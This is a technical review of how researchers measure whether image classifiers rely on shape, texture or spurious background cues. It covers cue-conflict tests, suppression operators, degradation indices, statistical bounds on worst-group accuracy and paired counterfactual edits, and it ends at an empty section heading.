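Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. This network had a shape bias of 81%, so the texture preference came from the training data and not from the architecture alone.

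Geirhos and colleagues also note in a footnote to the original paper that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. In a control experiment, they filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer, and the CNNs' texture bias was weaker. They considered those images harder to interpret, but the difference suggests that the measured preference depends partly on how the cues are combined.

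### The 2026 critique of the stylised images

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the stylised images give unstable estimates of preference. Part of the problem is that each cue contains some of the other. Style transfer separates "shape" from "texture" using a neural network's internal features, which may not match what people mean by those words. Kim and colleagues compared networks' per-category accuracy on the stylised images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edges. Accuracy on the stylised shapes correlated mainly with accuracy on edges and did not track accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the stylised textures also correlated with the shape measures, which suggests that the textures contained some shape. This is to be expected when a texture is made of many bottles, since each bottle has an outline.

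The procedure also doesn't control how strong each cue is. When it combines a keyboard's shape with elephant skin, the keyboard becomes unrecognisable. A network that labels this image "elephant" may not prefer texture to shape, because texture is the only cue it could have recognised.

Their third objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often the network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does a network with 80% and 20%. The first network matches neither cue on 90% of images. Shape bias can also rise just because the network gets worse at recognising texture. Kim and colleagues counted the top choice among all the network's labels and found that CNNs trained on ImageNet matched the shape on 4% of the stylised images and the texture on 21%. The ratio leaves out the other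 predictions, about three-quarters of the total, which matched neither cue.

The last objection is to scoring over a restricted set of labels. Suppose a network's top three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, and the scoring considers only cats and dogs. The answer is then scored as "cat", even though the network classified the image as a rabbit. With restricted labels, the average accuracies rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. The effect on shape bias varied a lot between networks. Restricting the labels raised shape bias only from just under 0.20 to 0.22 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.74 for a network with strong adversarial training (training on images altered to cause errors).

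### The replacement images and metric

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. The shape images show white contours on a black background. To make the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them to remove its structure.

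They recruited 88 people, of whom 66 classified the new images and 22 the old ones. Besides accuracy, they computed Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far participants agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Old images, shape | Old images, texture | New images, shape | New images, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
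| Human agreement (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| CNN accuracy, all labels | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

The low human scores for the old textures also affect how to interpret the 95.9% shape bias in people. Participants still mostly named the shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it and name the texture. That may reflect a strong habit of using shape, but people correctly name only 42% of the textures, so participants may also have named the shape because they didn't recognize the texture.

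However, the comparison between the two sets is not entirely fair. Participants had to find both the shape and the texture in each old image, whereas each new image contains only one cue. Two cues in one picture are bound to interfere with each other somewhat, so some of the disagreement may come from the conflict itself and not from bad images.

The new metric replaces accuracy with the *mean reciprocal rank*. The researchers sort all the network's labels by score and find the position $r$ of the correct one. The image then counts as $1/r$, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.01 for hundredth. The average over $N$ images is the network's sensitivity to the cue:

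$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}, \qquad \text{Texture-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}.$$

Shape preference is still a ratio, the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. But Kim and colleagues also report the two sensitivities separately, so a network that recognises both cues well no longer looks the same as one that recognises neither.

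This changed several conclusions. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, which fits the conclusion that Burgert and colleagues reached by suppressing cues. On the old images, the strongly adversarially trained network had a shape bias of 0.74 under restricted labels, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary network, so it seemed to rely much more on shape. On the new images, its shape sensitivity was 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network, and its texture sensitivity was lower too. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to 2, shape bias rose on the old images, but sensitivity to both cues fell on the new ones.

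They also compared 32 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. They expected four families of training methods to increase shape preference and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. Results on the new benchmark matched all five expectations. On the old benchmark, only methods that distort texture clearly had the expected effect, and adversarial training produced the largest increase in measured shape preference. The expectations are reasonable, but a benchmark's results can match them even if it measures something other than preference.

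The new benchmark no longer contains any cue conflict. It measures how well a network recognises each cue when the other is absent, using different categories for shape and texture. Kim and colleagues' claim that this still evaluates preference, and more precisely than before, seems too strong. A network might recognise hourglasses from contours and strawberries from their surface equally well, and still follow texture whenever the two cues disagree. The ratio also depends on the choice of categories. The researchers selected ones that both people and networks could recognise easily, so a value near one half for an ordinary CNN is partly a result of that selection. When they used less distinctive categories, none of the four expected increases in shape preference was statistically significant.

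The criticism of the ratio and of the restricted labels holds whether or not the new images are a good substitute. Anyone who uses conflict images with more than two classes can report the share of predictions that match the core feature, the share that match the cue and the share that match neither.

### Why conflict accuracy doesn't measure the size of the cue's effect

A prediction is correct whenever the correct label has the highest score, by however little. Suppose that a two-class network gives the correct label a lead of $M$ when the cue is neutral, and that $M$ varies from image to image. An aligned cue adds $\delta$ to the lead, and a conflicting cue subtracts $\delta$. Then

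$$\text{Acc}_{\text{aligned}} = P(M > -\delta), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{conflict}} = P(M > \delta),$$

and the gap between them is $P(-\delta < M \le \delta)$. Residual reliance in this example is $\delta$. The gap is the share of images that are close enough to the decision threshold for the cue to push them across it, and it depends on $M$ as much as on $\delta$. If $M$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, three hypothetical networks might look like this:

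| Average lead from the core feature | Cue's effect $\delta$ | Accuracy on aligned inputs | Accuracy on conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 99.997% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 99.4% |

The first two networks rely on the cue equally, although the first misclassifies 16% of conflict inputs and the second almost none. The third relies on the cue two and a half times as much as the first, yet its accuracy on conflict inputs is 15 points higher. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7% after one epoch and 60.0% after 300. A stronger response to the bird could explain all of that increase, even if the response to the background did not weaken.

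In this example, the average lead is exactly $2\delta$ larger on aligned inputs than on conflict inputs. If the network's scores are available, comparing average leads within a class would therefore recover $\delta$, even when the network makes no errors. This requires that the aligned and conflict inputs differ only in the cue.

### How much a perfect score can establish

The number of conflict inputs also limits what a test can establish about errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and the $n$ test inputs are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is at least 5% is

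$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. Zero errors on $n$ conflict inputs therefore leaves a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the error rate.

*Mind the GAP* (2024) and *ExMap* (2024) both list 642 Waterbirds test images in each of the two waterbird groups and 2,255 in each of the two landbird groups, which add up to the full test set of 5,794. The figures for the smallest groups in the other datasets come from LaBonte and colleagues, who also used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. The cue in CivilComments is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion.

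| Dataset | Smallest test group | Images or texts | 95% upper bound after zero errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 180 | 1.7% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds over land (and over water) | 642 | 0.47% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with a negation word | 886 | 0.34% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention no identity | 6,455 | 0.05% |

A perfect score on Waterbirds would still be compatible with an error on one in every 214 waterbirds over land. For blond men in CelebA, the figure is one in 60. The Waterbirds validation set, which researchers use to choose between models, contains only 133 waterbirds over land, so a perfect score there would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 2.3%. A researcher would need about 3,000 conflict inputs, with no errors, to bring this upper bound down to 0.1%.

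Actual scores are well below 100%, so their uncertainty is larger. The best Waterbirds result that LaBonte and colleagues report for their own methods is 93.0%. With 642 images, its standard error is about 1 point, so a 95% interval extends roughly 2 points either way. Two other methods in the same comparison scored 92.6% and 92.4%, which is too close to rank the three. The published margins of error describe variation between three training runs, all tested on the same images. Worst-group accuracy is also the smallest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be slightly lower than the worst group's true accuracy.

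The bound also assumes that future conflict inputs resemble those in the test set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) examines what happens when they don't. In its Waterbirds experiment, the minority group still had the "wrong" background but a different mix of species at test time, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most of the existing methods. A bound on the error rate also does not give a bound on $\delta$, however many test images are used.

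### The case for conflict tests

Despite these limits, conflict tests directly measure the failure that matters in use. If a network labels a waterbird as a landbird because it is standing on grass, the user gets a wrong answer, whereas a shift in the score that never changes a label may have no practical consequences. Worst-group accuracy even provides a guarantee. If a share $q_g$ of future inputs comes from group $g$, overall accuracy is

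$$\sum_g q_g\,\text{Acc}_g \;\ge\; \min_g \text{Acc}_g,$$

so no change in the proportions of the groups can push accuracy below the worst-group figure. The guarantee uses the true accuracies and holds only if the inputs within each group stay the same, which is why the experiment with different species matters.

The tests also need only the network's predictions, so a researcher can run them on a commercial model without seeing its weights or activations, and can compare networks with completely different architectures. Geirhos and colleagues could compare people and networks on the same images, which would be impossible with a method that modifies neurons. When the conflict groups occur naturally, the errors can't be side effects of editing the inputs.

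Failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it. If a network's accuracy is high on aligned inputs of a class and much lower on otherwise similar conflict inputs, the network relies on the cue, and no analysis of its internals could overturn that conclusion. High accuracy on both groups supports only the weakest of the four claims about full replacement, which is that predictions follow the core feature on conflict inputs.

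Someone still has to know what the cue is and which inputs contain it. The choice of dataset can also change the conclusion. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the methods that did best on one benchmark often did poorly on another, and that some benchmarks didn't meaningfully measure a method's performance. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

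## Tests that suppress one cue and record the loss of accuracy

Conflict tests set cues against each other, but in most photographs those cues agree. A cat's shape and fur both indicate "cat", and a network may need one in particular, need both, or work with either one alone. Since 2025, three studies have suppressed one cue at a time to test whether image classifiers depend more on shape or on texture. The first found that CNNs trained on ImageNet depend mainly on shape, the second that they depend more on texture, and the third that texture dominates because of the architecture. Each study also used a different method to suppress the cues.

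### The case against a texture bias

Burgert and colleagues separate reliance from preference partly because the texture in stylised conflict images covers the background as well as the object, and so occupies more of the image than the shape does. Two earlier studies measured the effect of this background texture. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), a ResNet-50's texture preference rose linearly as the textured background faded in from white. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that shape bias increased in every model as the background texture became more transparent. A preference that depends on the background is weak evidence of how much a network needs texture to recognise a cat in an ordinary image.

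Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and mostly chose the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They suppressed the cues in four ways:

- To suppress *global shape*, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To suppress *local shape*, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
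- To suppress *texture*, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To suppress *colour*, they turned the image grey.

Twenty people did the same task. Each person saw only one version of each image, for 200 milliseconds, then chose among 16 written category names. The table gives accuracy on the suppressed images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

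| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on captioned images) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

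Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. The two ResNet-50 rows support the point about training because they share the same architecture.

However, the newer recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so the network trains on pictures with artificial block edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test pictures may affect their results, and the training settings they compiled suggest that the effect could be large. The eight networks listed as trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy when local shape was missing, while the four others kept between 22% and 42%. The networks differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that CutMix made the difference, but a smaller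 loss may reflect only earlier training on similarly damaged pictures.

### What the checks on the operators could detect

To check that each operator suppressed the right cue, Burgert and colleagues computed two texture measures and two shape measures. The texture measures were the brightness variance within small windows and the share of the image's energy at high spatial frequencies. The shape measures compared the altered image's edges and brightness gradients with those of the original. A score of 1 means no change. The bilateral filter left an average texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left a texture score of 1.00 and a shape score of 0.18. Each operator therefore mainly affected its target, but the shuffle suppressed shape more than the filter suppressed texture.

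The perfect texture score for shuffling also doesn't rule out a change in texture. Shuffling creates new edges where unrelated pieces meet, and these edges add high-frequency energy. Burgert and colleagues cap both texture measures at 1, so the scores don't reflect any increase above that level.

Burgert and colleagues tested whether the edges between shuffled pieces reduce accuracy on their own by drawing them onto the unshuffled image. For the ResNet-50 with basic training, the lines alone reduced relative accuracy to 81% with a 4 × 4 grid and 54% with an 8 × 8 grid, while shuffling reduced it to 55% and 7%. Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the lines don't explain the whole effect, but the lines produced between two-fifths and half of the loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the 8 × 8 lines.

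A rough calculation from these numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the strength of the operators. If the accuracy loss is proportional to the share of the score removed, removing texture completely would lower the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 43 percentage points (20.5 ÷ 0.48), and removing local shape completely would lower it by 88 (72.4 ÷ 0.82). The lines alone lower accuracy by 19 points with the 4 × 4 grid and 46 with the 8 × 8 grid. If the loss from the lines in a 6 × 6 grid lies somewhere between, subtracting it from the 72.4 points before dividing by 0.82 gives a shape figure of 32 to 65 points, a range that includes the texture figure. The calculation assumes that the effects add up and that the two scores are comparable, and neither assumption has much support, but it does show that the published numbers aren't enough to determine which cue matters more.

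The loss also depends on the classification task. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape still reduced accuracy more in 88% of the classes, but the loss from removing texture was almost twice as large as with 16 broad categories. This may be because a network can recognise a dog without clear coat texture but needs that texture to identify the breed. Networks trained on aerial photographs lost much more accuracy without texture than those trained on everyday objects.

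### Putting shape damage and texture damage on one scale

Jiang and colleagues' main objection is that suppression operators differ in strength, so the loss of accuracy also depends on how much information about the category each operator destroys. An operator that turned every image into a plain grey rectangle would reduce any classifier to chance, whichever cue it used.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) replaces nominal severity levels with scores for how much the degraded image differs from the original. These scores are not enough to solve the problem, because two equally visible distortions can destroy very different amounts of information about the category. Jiang and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by five pixels, which greatly reduces both of Burgert and colleagues' shape measures, although anyone can still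 see what the object is.

Their alternative, the *Semantic Degradation Index* (SDI), measures how much harder it becomes to separate the categories after suppression. They compute it as follows:

1. They describe each image by a long list of numbers without using a neural network. They divide the image into 1, 4 and 16 regions and apply wavelets, which are filters that respond to brightness changes of a particular size at a particular place.
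2. They standardise the numbers from the clean images and compress them to at most 512 components. They then find the directions, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories. These steps use only the clean images, and the result stays fixed from then on.
3. They project the suppressed images into the same space. If $\mathbf z_i^c$ is the position of image $i$ under condition $c$, $\boldsymbol\mu_k^c$ the mean of the $n_k$ images in category $k$, and $\boldsymbol\mu^c$ the overall mean, the scatter between and within categories is

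$$S_B^c=\sum_k n_k\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_k^c-\boldsymbol\mu^c\rVert^2,\qquad S_W^c=\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\lVert\mathbf z_i^c-\boldsymbol\mu_k^c\rVert^2.$$

4. They divide one by the other, with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero, and compare the result with its value for clean images:

$$J_{\text{cond}}=\frac{S_B^c}{S_W^c+\epsilon},\qquad \text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{cond}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

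For example, suppose two equally large categories lie along one line with means of +2 and −2, and each has a variance of 1, so $J_{\text{clean}}=4$. If blurring moves the means to +1 and −1 without changing the variance, $J_{\text{cond}}=1$ and the SDI is 0.75. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before.

Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of each operator and plotted retained accuracy against SDI. Wherever the SDI ranges for texture and shape suppression overlapped, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under texture suppression at similar SDI values. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape under the operators they tested.

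### What produced the reversal

Jiang and colleagues also replaced both main operators, using Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter to suppress texture, and grid distortion instead of shuffling to suppress shape. Grid distortion moves the points of a regular grid and stretches the image between them, so it bends outlines without cutting them.

Before matching anything by SDI, they tested each operator at one fixed setting. A ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. The exception was EfficientNet, which kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion. Changing the operators and settings was therefore enough to reverse the order for most of the networks. Matching by SDI made the comparison fairer and extended the reversal to EfficientNet.

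Neither new operator suppresses only the cue it targets. Blur reduced the correlation of brightness gradients, one of the shape measures, to 0.57, whereas Burgert and colleagues' bilateral filter had left it at 0.86, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may come from weaker contours. Distortion also damages shape differently from shuffling, because a distorted cat's ears are still attached to its head, while shuffling may put half an ear next to a paw. A network that recognises short pieces of contour could still classify images with bent outlines but fail when the outlines are cut, so both sets of results could be correct for the same network.

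The SDI registers only the information that the wavelet features capture. These features depend on position, so bending a contour can move it from one feature to another without making the object harder to recognise. The SDI would then overstate the damage from distortion, and the matching would pair a mild distortion with a severe blur. The SDI may also overstate the damage from blur, which would bias the matching in the opposite direction. Standardisation gives faint fine-scale features the same weight as strong ones, so the SDI may count the loss of detail that networks never use. It is unclear which bias is larger. Computing the SDI for the five-pixel shift would be a simple test of the distortion bias.

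The reference space may also fit the 800 clean images too closely. With 512 components and 800 images, category means along the fitted directions would account for about 512/799, or 64%, of the variance even if the labels were random, which gives a $J$ of about 1.8. Jiang and colleagues compute $J_{\text{clean}}$ on the same images used for fitting, so some of the separability lost under suppression may never have been information about the category. Fitting the space on other photographs would remove this problem. They report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but these don't test the choice of features.

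Another way to measure the remaining information is to train a new network on the suppressed images. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) does this for a different task, identifying which image generator produced a picture. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on pictures with shuffled patches reached 99.43% accuracy when the patches were 32 × 32 pixels and 92.49% when they were 8 × 8. These accuracies indicate how much useful information survives shuffling, which is what the SDI is supposed to estimate, but not what a network trained on intact pictures relies on. Matching shape and texture operators by the accuracy of retrained networks would avoid handcrafted features but would require a new training run for every setting.

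### Squares, circles, stripes and dots

Changing the shape in a photograph without changing the texture is hard. Kayyam (2026) therefore used images that contain little besides shape and texture in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, the presentation of a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Each training image is 28 × 28 pixels and shows either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. Each shape always has the same texture, so either cue is enough to tell the classes apart, and both predict the label equally well. The texture covers only the object, following Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), who filled silhouettes of objects with surface textures.

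Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 images and repeated each run ten times. The networks were tested on ordinary images, images with swapped textures, images with only the shape, and images filled completely by the texture. The same networks and stimuli thus served for both a conflict test and a suppression test. Accuracy was nearly perfect on ordinary images. When textures were swapped, predictions followed the texture, and accuracy was higher with only texture than with only shape. Both tests therefore indicated that the networks relied more on texture than on shape. Results were similar on versions of two standard small-image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

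The accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes texture bias to "architectural inductive biases rather than data or optimization alone". Kayyam argues that convolutional filters cover only a small area at a time and that pooling layers discard exact positions. The experiment gives little support to this explanation. Kayyam also tested a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions, and a vision transformer, which can combine information from the whole image. Both also did better with only texture than with only shape, so convolution is unlikely to be the main cause.

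The stimuli may favour texture. The largest circle that fits inside a square covers 79% of it, so the two shapes differ only in the corners, while stripes and dots differ all over the object. On a 28 × 28 grid, the edge of a small circle is also jagged. Kayyam notes that shape is harder to remove than texture but doesn't match the strength of the two cues. A fairer test would make the stripes and dots fainter until each cue was equally easy to learn alone.

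Small images are also a poor test of whether local filters are the problem. In a typical small CNN with three blocks, each with a 3 × 3 convolution and 2 × 2 pooling, a unit at the end of the last block responds to an area of 22 × 22 pixels. That covers most of a 28 × 28 image but only a tenth of the width of a 224 × 224 photograph. Many objects in small images would fit within that area, so the network would not have to combine distant parts.

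Other experiments kept the architecture fixed and changed the training. Geirhos and colleagues had already given a ResNet-50 a strong shape bias in this way. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), aggressive random cropping of the training images increases texture bias. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small CNN to classify four shapes, each usually filled with its own texture. Its accuracy on conflict images was 6% after ordinary training and 81% when it was first trained on the shapes with random textures.

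Kayyam replies that such methods change a network's behaviour without changing its mechanism, and that the bias returns when the data change. Park and colleagues found something similar in photographs with added textures. One epoch of further training on images with highly predictive textures removed most of the benefit of earlier training without them. But the later training rewarded the use of texture, so the result doesn't show that the architecture was responsible.

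CNNs can also learn spatial arrangement when the task requires it. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, shuffled a network's internal features to avoid the artificial edges that shuffling an image creates. They trained a second network to classify objects from the features of a first network that saw only small patches. When they shuffled the features at test time, accuracy fell sharply on sketches, which have no texture, and only a little on photographs of animals. The networks learned the arrangement of parts only up to an intermediate scale, which gives some support to Kayyam's doubts about global shape. Still, how much the networks used shape depended heavily on the dataset. Kayyam's experiment supports the narrower claim that several kinds of small network mainly learn the texture when simple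 shapes and textures predict the label equally well.

### Different questions and unequal interventions

The original finding that networks follow texture when it conflicts with shape is compatible with Burgert and colleagues' finding that networks do well without texture. Suppose texture adds 3 to the score for the correct class and shape adds 2, and the network is right whenever the total is positive. When the cues conflict, the network always follows texture, by 3 to 2. But removing texture leaves a score of 2 and removing shape leaves a score of 3, so neither removal lowers accuracy. Conflict and suppression tests may therefore give different results whenever either cue would be enough alone, because only suppression tests measure whether the network can do without a cue.

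Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues disagree even though they ask the same question about similar networks and the same kind of images. They damaged the images in different ways and by different amounts. Until someone compares all four operators on one scale that doesn't depend on handcrafted features, the claims "CNNs rely more on shape" and "CNNs rely more on texture" each apply only to the operators used to test them. Kayyam's results differ from Burgert and colleagues' for another reason, which is that a network trained only on striped squares and dotted circles has learned a different task from one trained on photographs.

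### Suppressing a cue that is purely spurious

Matching the strength of different operators matters less for a spurious cue. In Waterbirds, the test only needs to show whether the background still has any effect, not whether it has a larger effect than the bird. One operator is enough, provided it does not also damage the core feature. But a change in accuracy is harder to interpret, because removing a spurious cue lowers accuracy on aligned inputs and raises it on conflict inputs.

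Park and colleagues' experiment with photographs shows both effects. They laid a semi-transparent texture over pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied λ, the strength of the texture's correlation with the class. With ten classes, λ = 0.10 means no correlation. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of existing networks and averaged the results over seven kinds of image features.

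| | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on matched images | 57.9% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy on conflict images | 56.9% | 44.9% |
| Conflict images given the texture's label | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Accuracy with the texture removed | 65.9% | 62.7% |

The two classifiers are almost equally accurate without the texture, although the second follows the texture on conflict images six times as often. A researcher who compared only the bottom row, which shows how well each classifier recognises the object, would miss most of this difference. That row needs to be compared with accuracy when the texture is present.

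For the classifier trained at λ = 0.75, removing the texture lowered accuracy by 29 points on matched images and raised it by 18 points on conflict images. If each texture appeared equally often with each object, 90% of the test images would be conflict images, and removing the texture would raise overall accuracy from about 50% to 63%. The test would then show no overall loss of accuracy, as in the worked two-feature model.

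Removing the texture can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to reliance on it, so a classifier trained without the correlation between texture and label is a useful control. At λ = 0.10, where the texture carries no information about the label, removing it raised accuracy by 8 points on matched images and 9 on conflict images, presumably because the texture partly hides the object. If it hides the object equally for both classifiers, subtracting these gains gives a better estimate of the cue's own effect at λ = 0.75. The estimate is a loss of about 37 points on matched images and a gain of about 9 on conflict images.

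Natural shortcuts rarely allow such a clean comparison. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) tested ResNet-50 networks on images with artificial fog, which mainly alters broad variations in brightness. Even the lightest fog reduced accuracy by as much as 70% on tasks that depend on texture, but it barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the drop to shortcuts in those broad variations. This is plausible, but fog may also make the texture harder to see, and a comparison with a different dataset can't rule that out.

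With suitable controls, a drop in accuracy on aligned inputs is good evidence that a network still uses the suppressed spurious cue. Unchanged accuracy is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the suppression may have left part of the cue in place or the core feature may have been strong enough to keep every label correct. Recording the change in the network's score on each image solves the problem of a strong core feature, but not that of incomplete suppression.

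## Counterfactual edits that change only the cue

A suppression test usually compares a network's accuracy on two sets of inputs. A paired test measures how much the output changes between two versions of the same input that differ only in the cue, such as the same duck over a lake and over a forest. Since the core feature is the same in both versions, any change must come from the cue or from a fault in the edit. The paired test directly checks whether editing the cue leaves the outputs unchanged, a property that Veitch and colleagues formalised as counterfactual invariance.

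### Choosing the edit and the output

A researcher can swap the cue for one that points to another label, remove it, or replace it with a variant drawn at random. These edits give different results for the same network. In the two-feature model, a swap moves the score twice as far as removal does, and a random draw from two equally likely variants has the same effect as a swap half the time and no effect otherwise. To remove a cue, the researcher must also choose what replaces it, because a picture always has some background, and a plain grey one may be unfamiliar to the network.

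The researcher can record the change in the predicted label, the probability or the logit. The label changes only if the edit pushes the score across the decision threshold, so accuracy in the worked two-feature model stayed perfect even though each swap moved the logit by about 2.2. Probabilities are more sensitive than labels, but they must lie between 0 and 1, so the same logit shift has less effect on a confident prediction. A fall of 1 in the logit lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, but lowers one of 99% only to 97.3%.

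Averaging the changes can also hide reliance. Suppose half of the birds start over land and half over water, and the researcher swaps every background and averages the change in the "waterbird" score. If each move to water adds 2 and each move to land subtracts 2, the average is zero. Always subtracting the land version's score from the water version's gives an average of 2 instead. Even then, the effects cancel if water raises the score for ducks and lowers it by the same amount for an equal number of gulls.

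Absolute or squared changes can't cancel out when averaged, but they also include every other disturbance the edit causes. If an edit adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to the scores, the average absolute change is about 0.4 even for a network that ignores the cue. It is therefore best to report both the signed average, with all edits in the same direction, and the average squared change.

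### How much error the cue adds

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, relate the squared variation to prediction error. Their predictor $h$ outputs a number from a core feature $z_c$ and a cue $z_s$, and $y$ is the correct value. Let $\bar h(z_c)$ be the predictor's average output for a given core feature, taken over the cues that occur with it at deployment. Then

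$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar h)^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the error of a predictor that doesn't use the cue, and the second is the variance that the cue causes in the output. The equation holds if, at deployment, the cue adds no information about $y$ beyond what the core feature gives. Expanding the square on the left produces a cross term, the average of $2(h-\bar h)(\bar h-y)$. With the core feature fixed, $h-\bar h$ varies only with the cue and $\bar h-y$ varies only with $y$. The two are independent under the condition above, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, which is zero because $h-\bar h$ averages to zero by definition.

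The condition always holds if the core feature determines $y$ exactly. If it leaves some uncertainty that the cue helps resolve, the cross term remains, and removing the cue may make predictions worse. The equation applies only to squared error, not to accuracy.

A paired test can estimate the second term without labels. When an input has two equally likely versions, with outputs $h_0$ and $h_1$, the output variance for that input is $(h_1-h_0)^2/4$.

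For example, let $y = f_c$ and $h = 0.6f_c + 0.3f_s$, where both features are +1 or −1. If the cue is set by a coin toss at deployment, the error is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$, and the cue contributes 0.09 of it. If the cue still matches the label in 90% of cases, the error is only 0.058, which is less than the 0.16 that would remain without the cue's term. The equation still holds, but $\bar h$ now includes the cue's average contribution, and the variance term falls to 0.032. Variance measured on data in which the cue still follows the label therefore understates reliance. Testing every input with both versions of the cue avoids this.

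In Tanaka and colleagues' own experiment, the edit provably leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is rare in work on images and text. A network predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms search for a function's lowest value using only the order of the values they find. Stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order therefore doesn't change how the algorithms behave, which the researchers confirmed by rerunning them on all 240 test problems. But it does change 23 of the 59 numerical features that the network receives as input.

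Before the stretching, the network's $R^2$ was 0.85. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always gives the average.) Afterwards it was 0.23, and four other random stretches gave values between −0.04 and 0.13. A reference network trained only on the 36 unaffected features scored 0.45 before and after. The first network could also use those 36 features, but it relied on the others enough to do worse than the reference after the stretching.

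The test problems come from 24 families of functions, and the reference network might not lead on other families. When Tanaka and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, the 95% interval for its lead included zero, but the interval for the first network's drop did not. They also note that the 23 features carry some valid information as well as the cue, so their equation applies only to the part of that information that loses its relation to $y$.

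### Keeping the cue and replacing the rest

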